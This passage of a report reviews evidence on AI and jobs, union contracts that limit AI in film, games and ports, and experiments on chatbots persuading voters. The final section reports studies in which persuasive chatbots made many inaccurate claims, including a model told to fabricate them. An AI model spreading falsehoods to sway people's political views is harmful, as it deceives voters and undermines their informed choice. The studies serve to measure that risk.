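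The Yale and Stanford results are compatible. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among those workers is about 0.6 percent of all employment, too little to noticeably change the national mix of occupations. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that Chandar himself earlier found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in national survey data.

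Small groups of workers can still suffer losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online marketplace for freelancers, where writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Freelance markets react quickly because clients can stop ordering work without having to lay anyone off.

Two studies of recent graduates appear to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the majors most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and that their initial earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026,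 compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

Both can be right. A marketing graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less, so harm can show up in earnings but not in unemployment rates. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all graduates, including nurses and teachers, whose results could hide a decline among graduates with the majors most exposed to AI.

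### Programmers

Programming is a good place to look for job losses from AI, because people use AI so heavily for it. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tracked "coders", people in occupations for which programming is an important skill. Coders made up about 3.7 percent of American employment. Their employment grew by nearly 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterward.

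Trouble in the industries that employ coders could have caused some of that slowdown. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. If a software company loses customers and cuts coders and other staff alike by a tenth, the share of coders doesn't change. But if it replaces coders with AI and keeps everyone else, the share falls. After this adjustment, annual growth in coder employment was still about 3 percentage points lower than before ChatGPT.

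There are between five and six million coders, so growth that was three percentage points a year slower for a little over three years adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs than the earlier trend would have produced. The number of coders was still rising, and employers never created many of the missing jobs, so this doesn't mean 500,000 people lost their jobs.

Crane and Soto think AI is having a measurable effect on some groups, but they caution that people who might have become coders may have found good jobs elsewhere, and that occupations can change so that people do similar work under another title. They also note that the calculation leaves out jobs that AI creates by making the whole economy more productive. The industry adjustment also can't detect over-hiring of coders in particular. If companies hired too many coders in 2021 but not too many accountants, a later correction would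 look the same as replacement by AI. But the slowdown persisted when Crane and Soto left out the pandemic period, so over-hiring is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Others expect AI to increase the demand for programmers. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper and better software has so far increased demand enough to create more jobs for developers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, also reject the idea that coding agents will replace the profession. Slower growth is consistent with both positions so far. Demand hasn't risen enough to maintain the earlier pace of hiring, but Crane and Soto expect any boost from cheaper software to take time.

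### Rival explanations

Any of several other changes could have hurt young office workers' job prospects at about the time AI arrived. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Remote work had made it easier to send jobs abroad, and perhaps harder to train beginners.

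Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in one respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates. The table shows how much more slowly young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap at ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
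|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 |
| How often job ads offer remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and graduates together | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how expensive borrowing affected consultancies or software firms. Better evidence is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. If high rates had caused the gap, it should have started to close then.

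Over-hiring in technology probably explains little of the result, since leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. But other industries also hired unusually during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed. Their relative employment was back at its old level by November 2022 and then fell about 17 points below it. If this were simply a correction of the pandemic boom, the fall would have stopped at the old level.

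That doesn't prove that AI caused the rest. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) documents an earlier decline, which may have continued after ChatGPT's release. A Census Bureau study by Tucker, summarized in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), found that hiring of young workers in exposed industries fell immediately after the release, but part of that fall may also have started earlier.

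To test whether outsourcing or remote work explained young workers' job losses, the Stanford team looked at AI-exposed jobs that must be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young workers lost ground there too, so outsourcing is unlikely to be the only cause. The test is indirect, because American payroll records don't show how many people a company hired abroad. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job ads, found that remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI and weak hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records and still found a link to AI, so the disagreement may come from differences in the data.

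Education is the most serious difficulty. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Graduates may have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's real effect.

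These two possibilities are hard to separate because few jobs that require a degree have little exposure to AI, which leaves little to compare against. Graduates hold no more than 35 percent of the jobs in any of the least exposed occupations. However, among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which falling standards among graduates can't explain.

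### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

News reports about AI layoffs mostly rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employers give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28 percent, to AI, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

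The AI share of announced layoffs grew while the total fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down 41 percent from the year before. Much of the drop came from the government, which had made huge cuts in 2025, but the total for all other employers also fell by nearly a quarter. The AI total for 2026 amounts to fewer than one job per thousand employed Americans.

The monthly figures are erratic. November's AI total was more than 16 times October's, and AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown that much in a month. One large announcement can cause most of such a change. In November, Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Ohio led all states that month with 15,790 announced cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those cuts were Procter & Gamble's and were counted as AI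 cuts, one company accounted for most of November's AI total, and its cuts were to be spread over four years.

Companies may also falsely blame AI for layoffs, which Sam Altman has accused some of doing and called "AI washing". A company that hired too many people or is losing customers can present layoffs to investors as modernization. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger's firm and the labor-data company Lightcast that a layoff plan should name the work AI will change. By that standard, an insurer that says software now handles simple claims is more believable than one that mentions only "efficiency".

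In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the companies citing AI in November included insurers and consumer product makers as well as technology companies, and that they linked AI to long-term plans for their work. More detailed plans would make the claims easier to check, though plans can fail or change.

Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect. A company that fears bad publicity may avoid mentioning AI, and one that stops replacing junior staff who leave has no layoffs to announce. The ADP records suggest that most of the change comes from reduced hiring, which a count of layoffs would miss.

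*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job losses using claims for unemployment benefits, which record actual layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an early finding from this work as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI. The ADP records show no such rise among young workers in exposed jobs, so California may be ahead of the rest of the country, or the finding may reflect the state's large technology industry.

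### The labor market in late 2026

The American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. Even so, unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The rate fell partly because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

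People who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, and economists who foresee harm from AI expect many people to stop looking. Low unemployment is therefore weaker evidence against AI job losses than it seems. But a shrinking labor force isn't evidence of AI job losses either. One economist whom Carbonaro quotes mentions an aging workforce and lower immigration, both of which would shrink it even without AI.

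AI doesn't seem to explain most of November's job losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000. These industries depend mostly on physical work or on serving people in person. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Insurance fits the AI explanation better, since it involves a lot of paperwork and has lost jobs for 13 months in a row. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most in any month on Challenger's records.

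### What would settle the dispute

If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should fall first and furthest at employers that adopt it, and for the tasks they hand over to it. The gap should keep growing even when interest rates fall and hiring recovers elsewhere. If high interest rates or pandemic over-hiring are the main cause, the gap should close as those pressures ease, and employers that don't use AI should have cut junior hiring just as much.

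Some of the American evidence suggests that AI is contributing to the fall in young people's employment. In the occupations most exposed to AI, their employment fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have. The Danish comparison of individual employers is more direct, and it is evidence against AI being the cause.

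Updating that comparison to cover 2025 and 2026 would be especially useful. It would still have to account for companies choosing whether to adopt AI, since those already planning to shrink may be more eager to try it. The best test would compare employers that got AI earlier or later for reasons unrelated to staffing, such as when a software contract came up for renewal.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every worker in the country, be updated often and include each person's age and occupation. Such records would show whether young people who miss out on AI-exposed jobs at large firms find similar work at smaller ones, move into other occupations or leave the labor force. The ADP figures would overstate the national loss if these people found similar work at smaller firms. The unemployment rate wouldn't count those who left the labor force.

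## What unions have demanded and won

Unlike people answering a poll, workers who strike give up pay, so their demands are good evidence of what they most want to prevent. This evidence is imperfect because a union strikes for a whole package, usually with wages at the center, and what it wins depends on how badly employers need its members back. A union may drop a demand that matters a great deal to its members because it lacks the power to win it.

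American screenwriters, actors and dockworkers have all gone on strike since 2023 with new technology among their main grievances.

### The screenwriters

On May 1, 2023, the day before film and television writers went on strike, their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA, 2023), published a chart of its demands and the studios' replies. The guild wanted a contract under which AI could not write or rewrite scripts or supply source material, and studios could not train AI on members' work. The studios, which bargain together as the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, rejected the proposal and offered a yearly meeting about advances in technology. The alliance told TIME that AI needed "a lot more discussion".

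After a 148-day strike, the writers won rules that stop studios from using AI scripts to pay them less, though they didn't win a ban on such scripts. Writing a new screenplay pays more than rewriting an existing one, and it gives the writer a stronger claim to screen credit and to *separated rights*, such as payments for sequels. Without the rules, a studio could have had a chatbot produce a rough script and then hired a person to "rewrite" it for the lower fee.

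*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the clause that prevents this, under which an AI draft is disregarded when deciding writers' pay and credit. In its example, a studio gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay, with no other material, and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts from nothing. If Writer B later revises Writer A's version, Writer B gets the rewrite minimum, and Writer A's work counts toward the credit.

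The clause partly addresses the fear that studios would hire writers piecemeal to repair AI-generated drafts. Writers may still have to do that work, but they get a first writer's pay for it. Studios must also tell writers when they hand over AI-generated material. They can't make writers use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though they can require other software, such as a plagiarism detector. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent.

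The rule covers only AI text that nobody has published or used before, so a studio could evade it by publishing an AI-written novel and then paying someone the lower rate to adapt it. The studios promised not to publish AI text for that purpose, though the guild might find the purpose hard to prove.

Studios can still generate scripts with AI, as Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over, and Yes, Studios Can Use AI* pointed out. The contract didn't settle whether they could train AI on writers' work, and both sides kept their legal rights on that question. The studios first offered to meet with the guild once a year, then agreed to meet twice a year if the guild asked.

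The AI clause also doesn't stop a studio from hiring fewer writers, but the contract's new staffing minimums for television series do more to prevent that. A second chart that WGA (2023) published after the strike lists them: three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to 12 episodes, and six for anything longer. Before the strike, the studios had refused to make a counteroffer on staffing. The minimums apply whether or not AI is the reason a studio wants a smaller staff, although a single writer may still write a whole season alone.

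The guild valued its original demands at $429 million a year, the studios' last offer before the strike at $86 million and the final contract at $233 million. By these estimates, the strike closed about 43 percent of the gap between the studios' offer and the guild's demands. The chart gives no separate value for the AI terms, so nobody can work out how many days of lost pay the writers would have accepted for those terms alone.

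### The writers' 2026 contract

By the next round of talks, in March 2026, the writers' main concern about AI was how studios used old scripts. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in a deal involving Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Davies reports in *'They're willing to fight.' WGA leaders brace for tough negotiations* that John August, a co-chair of the guild's negotiating committee, argued that writers "are owed money" when companies use their work to generate AI output. Few observers expected another strike, because many guild members were struggling to find work.

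In their contract, WGA (2026), the writers won a requirement that a studio notify the guild if it licenses scripts for AI training, and meet to discuss the license if the guild asks. The clause applies only when an outside company pays for the license and uses the scripts to train a commercial system that is open to the public and creates new material. It doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model on its own scripts or licenses them to a sister company.

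The contract doesn't require studios to share the license money with writers; it makes pay, "if any", a subject for discussion. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members from the guild's western branch, WGA West, describes the notice as "including any remuneration for writers", which could be misread as a promise of payment. In October 2026 the guild also backed *The New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI over AI training.

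The largest gains in 2026 were for health insurance. The WGA's summary of the deal projects $280 million in new company contributions to the guild's health fund over the life of the contract. In return, the guild accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The studios had wanted five years. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary "fairly light" on AI.

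Writers approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456. About 9,000 had voted in 2023, nearly twice as many as this time, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*.

With work scarce and the health fund short of money, the guild seems to have put insurance ahead of stronger limits on AI. Americans in general also worry more about healthcare costs than about AI. But the guild may also have concluded that the studios would make concessions on insurance and not on AI. The contract lasts until May 2030, which is a long time to wait for better terms when the technology changes every few months.

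The guild is also an employer. In a chart comparing its proposals with those of its staff's union, WGA West said that it had no intention of using generative AI, that it would bargain with the union if it ever did, and that no one would lose a job as a result. Its own members have no such guarantee from the studios, but the promise requires little of an employer that doesn't plan to use the technology.

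### The actors

Unlike the writers, the actors were concerned that AI can imitate a particular person's face, voice and movements. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, wanted studios to get permission before training AI on actors' work, and to get actors' consent and pay them before copying them. The union rejected a proposal that the studios called groundbreaking, according to LAist's *WGA says studios are trying to get striking writers to cave*. The actors went on strike in July 2023 for 118 days.

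The 2023 contract that followed set different rules for two uses of AI. Studios needed a performer's consent, and had to pay, to use a *digital replica*, which is a copy of a real performer. A *synthetic performer* is a figure that AI generates without copying anyone in particular. No individual could consent to its use, so the contract required studios to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

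Requiring consent protects a star, who can refuse to be copied and still get the part, better than an unknown actor who needs the job and may feel obliged to sign.

Video game performers went on strike over similar issues in July 2024. The strike lasted 320 days, according to Network ISA's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*, and 95 percent of voters approved the resulting contract. Game companies now need a performer's written permission to make a replica. Value the Markets' *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* adds that companies must pay for the time a performer spends helping to create the replica and must report how they used it. A performer's permission remains valid after death unless the performer limits it.

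Performers can also suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025). This protects the union's bargaining power, because a strike would put much less pressure on a company that could keep producing new dialogue with strikers' replicas. The contract still lets companies use replicas to the extent that performers agree.

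In 2026, film and television actors negotiated new limits on synthetic performers without a strike. Producers stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). A producer who wants to use one must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer brings that value.

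If the union and the producer can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the damages may exceed what a human actor would have earned in the role. If they were limited to that amount, a producer would lose little by breaking the rule.

"Significant additional value" is vague, and the first arbitrators to apply it may decide what it means. A producer might argue that a synthetic can do stunts no person could survive, or that audiences like it. The most jobs depend on whether a lower cost counts as added value. Union leaders expect the rules to keep the use of AI actors minimal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). More than 90 percent of voters approved the contract, but only about 19 percent of eligible members voted, so the result is weak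 evidence of how satisfied the rest are.

### The dockworkers

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States have fought for decades over automation, mostly of cranes, vehicles and gates. In June 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off contract talks over an automated gate that checked trucks in and out at the port of Mobile, Alabama. The union wanted a ban on automation, including partial automation in which a person still supervises the machine.

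About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike on October 1, 2024. Two days later the employers agreed to raise wages by about 62 percent over six years, and the union sent its members back to work while talks about automation continued. The two sides reached an agreement in January 2025, and nearly 99 percent of the union members who voted approved it the following month.

The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without any human involvement, but it doesn't include the ban on partial automation that the union had asked for. Employers can bring in new equipment under agreed procedures, with jobs guaranteed for union members. One worker could still end up supervising machines that replaced several workers, depending on the staffing the two sides agree on for each kind of equipment.

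The dockworkers won a large raise in three days, while the writers needed almost five months to get much less. A closed port stops imports at once, but a studio can keep showing films it has already made. The strength of a clause therefore reflects a union's bargaining power as much as its members' fears. Higher wages also make machines a better investment for employers, so the dockworkers had more reason to insist on limits to automation after winning the raise.

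| Contract | Main protection | What employers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters, 2023 | AI drafts can't lower a writer's pay or credit | generate scripts with AI |
| Screenwriters, 2026 | notice of some AI training licenses | license scripts without paying the writers |
| Video game performers, 2025 | consent and pay for replicas | use any replica the performer agrees to |
| Screen actors, 2026 | a test for using synthetic performers | use synthetics that pass the test |
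| Dockworkers, 2025 | no fully automated terminals or equipment | introduce partly automated equipment |

The dockworkers' contract is the only one of these that bans a kind of technology outright. The others make AI more expensive to use or give workers a say in how employers use it.

### Wider demands and a vetoed bill

Unions in other industries want advance notice of new systems, a say before employers introduce them, limits on electronic surveillance and on firing by software, and a share of the gains. Under American labor law, employers with a union generally have to bargain over how a new technology affects workers, including issues such as severance pay and retraining. They don't always have to bargain over whether to introduce it, so unions try to write that requirement into contracts.

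In late 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a research group with close ties to unions, began a series of policy proposals with two other groups and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The first was about unemployment insurance and the wider safety net. In the second, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers are in the best position to see how AI affects their jobs, but need unions to act on what they see. Employers already had the upper hand before AI, and Poydock and Sanders want Congress to strengthen workers' position through laws such as the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form a union and would punish employers who illegally interfere.

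Poydock and Sanders point out that unions have already won contract clauses that limit surveillance and protect against displacement. These successes show that bargaining can work, but probably not how well it would work for most people, since stronger unions tend to be the ones that win such clauses. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* surveys union members about their experience with such clauses to examine whether they work in practice.

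Unions have also tried to get these protections through legislation, which would cover workers without a union contract. In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, introduced SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", with backing from the state's labor federation. It would have required employers to tell workers in writing before using software to make decisions about things like their pay or discipline. Employers could not have relied on software alone to discipline or fire anyone. If they relied mainly on it, a person would have had to review the result and consider other information.

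Business groups objected to the bill's cost and breadth. The legislature passed it in September, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. He said he shared the concern about misuse but thought the notice requirements were unfocused and would apply even to harmless tools. He also pointed to state privacy rules that already addressed some of the same issues.

SB 7 would have regulated software that makes decisions about workers, such as a program that scores warehouse staff on their speed and recommends whom to fire. Even if Newsom had signed it, employers could still have replaced workers with AI. A company could, for example, have replaced its entire call center with chatbots, provided a manager made the decision.

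### Why unions disagree

Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, finds that the main reason unions aren't leading it is data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Electricians, carpenters and plumbers build them, often under union contracts. Without data centers, private spending on nonresidential construction in June 2026 would have been nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier. In July, data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending.

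Construction work can pay well by the hour, but it is often unsteady. Data centers in Northern Virginia have given one local branch of the electricians' union many more hours of work and let it take on hundreds of apprentices. A federation of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026, and a labor agreement for a large data center campus in Michigan followed in April. Construction unions have also lobbied against laws that would pause or slow such projects.

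Other unions support a pause in data center construction. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction until Congress passes safeguards. Its supporters include unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants, according to Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*.

Unions' disagreement over data centers became public in late summer. Don Slaiman, who works for the Northern Virginia electricians, wrote in *The New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films and using chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, the president of a union of office workers, replied in *The Guardian* that labor should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. Each was defending members' jobs, and both can be right about their own members, because a data center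 can employ an electrician for a few years and run software that does a clerk's work for much longer.

Some unions work with AI companies. The American Federation of Teachers is working with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Sanders presented his bill, but she does not support a national halt to construction.

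Arria reports that union leaders who embrace AI are facing opposition from their own members. An earlier dispute of this kind began in January 2024, soon after the Hollywood strikes, when the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed an agreement with Replica Studios, a company that makes AI voices. The agreement set terms for copying performers' voices for video games, and union leaders presented it as a way to guarantee consent and fair pay. Several well-known voice actors said nobody had asked them, and some objected to helping such companies at all. The leaders expected AI voices to come anyway and wanted to set the terms, while critics thought an agreement would make AI voices more acceptable.

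Mills Rodrigo thinks these divisions have kept the labor movement from using public anger over data centers, which seven in ten Americans oppose in their area. The divisions also make a union's position poor evidence of whether AI is good or bad for workers in general, because unions answer to their own members.

### Data workers in Kenya

Some workers bargain over AI because they help make it. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them less than two dollars an hour. Some said the work had traumatized them.

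That May, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They wanted better pay, secure contracts and proper mental health care. Kenyan data labelers later set up their own association with similar aims.

Hollywood's writers bargain directly with the studios that use their work. Kenyan data workers usually have a contract with an outsourcing company, while a technology company abroad sets the budget and can move the work elsewhere. One such outsourcing company, Sama, ended its contract with OpenAI early and later stopped moderating content for Facebook, and many people lost their jobs as a result. More than 180 former Facebook moderators sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in Kenya. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it had no presence in the country, but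 in 2024 an appeals court allowed the case to proceed.

The unions mainly complained about how companies treat the workers behind AI, and much less about AI taking their members' jobs. Critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have raised the same issue, but American polls about AI and work hardly cover it.

### Workers without a union

In 2024 about one in ten American employees belonged to a union, but only about 6 percent of those in private companies did. Unions are rare in many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, marketing and accounting. People in these jobs may fear AI as much as screenwriters do, but without a union they have no contract to address that fear and no organized way to strike.

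Unions also mainly represent people who already have jobs. In the American payroll records, the clearest loss is among young people whom employers never hired. They can't vote on a contract or join a picket line, and a union under pressure may protect its current members by letting the employer hire fewer new workers.

The contracts don't mention human extinction either, but workers may still worry about it. Unions bargain over what an employer can grant, and no film studio or port operator can promise that AI will remain under human control.

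Two American research groups have proposed ways to cover workers without a union. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough, and recommends sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also proposes industry standard boards, where worker and employer representatives help set minimum conditions.

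Hollywood already has something close to sectoral bargaining. The major studios negotiate together and sign the same contract, so none of them can undercut the others by paying less for rewriting AI drafts. When companies bargain separately, one that agrees to limit AI may lose business to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to refuse. An industry-wide agreement would remove that reason, at least among companies in the same country. To help people looking for their first job, it would also have to include something like the writers' minimum staffing, because rules about consent and pay protect only people who have been hired.

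## Experiments on AI and political persuasion

A chatbot could talk to far more voters at once than a political campaign's volunteers can, for very little money, and fit its argument to each person's worries. People who see this as a threat to democracy fear that chatbots might talk voters into supporting a candidate or a policy, and that machine-written letters and posts might drown out those of real citizens.

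Two large studies from December 2025 tested the first possibility. Both found that a few minutes with a chatbot can change the political views people report. It's much less clear that this would change an election.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The larger study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science*. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

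A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained, or 3 to 4 points.

An earlier American study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study was much larger, so it could detect differences that a smaller one would miss, but its result on tailoring was similar. Giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point, which is surprising because so much public worry is about personalized manipulation.

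Other changes mattered more, as the table shows.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

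The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their *post-training*, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Smaller developers can therefore probably build persuasive AI too, although access to the best post-training could still add to the largest companies' power.

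The researchers also compared eight strategies. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to a person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. That doesn't prove that the facts themselves persuaded people, because a chatbot that lists a lot of facts may also seem more knowledgeable or more serious.

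Overall, 81 percent of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. With that instruction it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and a model that makes so many may run out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly, but it became no more persuasive. A campaign would gain little by lying on purpose, but it could still spread falsehoods by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

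Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would shift people's views by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Conversations about candidates

People may be more willing to change their minds about a policy than about whom to vote for. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants placed themselves on a 100-point scale between the two main candidates before and after exchanging messages with a chatbot that argued for one of them.

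The main results are gaps between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's. If the first group ends at 48 on the scale and the second at 51, the gap is 3 points, but each chatbot may have moved its group by only 1.5 points. So these gaps can't be compared directly with the British effects, which were measured against a control group. The Canadian and Polish figures below are for chatbots that were allowed to use facts.

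| Country | Participants | Gap in preference, in points | Gap in the share who would vote for each candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Among Americans, most of the shift toward the chatbot's candidate came from people who had opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes of conversation. Conversations about policy had roughly twice the effect of conversations about a candidate's character.

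The effect was probably smaller in the United States because nearly everyone there already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump. A fourth experiment fits this explanation. About 500 people talked to a chatbot about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a subject few voters had probably thought much about. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot that favored the measure ended up 15 points more supportive than opponents in a control group. Among people without strong views, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 23 points more supportive than those who heard the case against it. If this pattern holds elsewhere, chatbots are a bigger threat to obscure ballot questions and local races than to presidential elections.

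Facts mattered here too. When chatbots had to argue without them, the gap fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland. In Poland, telling some chatbots not to adapt to the person made no clear difference.

Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the American case, Lin and colleagues had 12 other models answer the same voters to test whether this was specific to one model. They used an AI system to check the claims, and a group of about 800 Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed with its ratings. But the ratings also reflect bias, not just false statements. The system gave zero out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and another praising Trump's integrity, partly for bias in both cases. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that the models have more information about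 some positions than others, so a chatbot can mislead even when told to stick to the truth.

### What a few points mean

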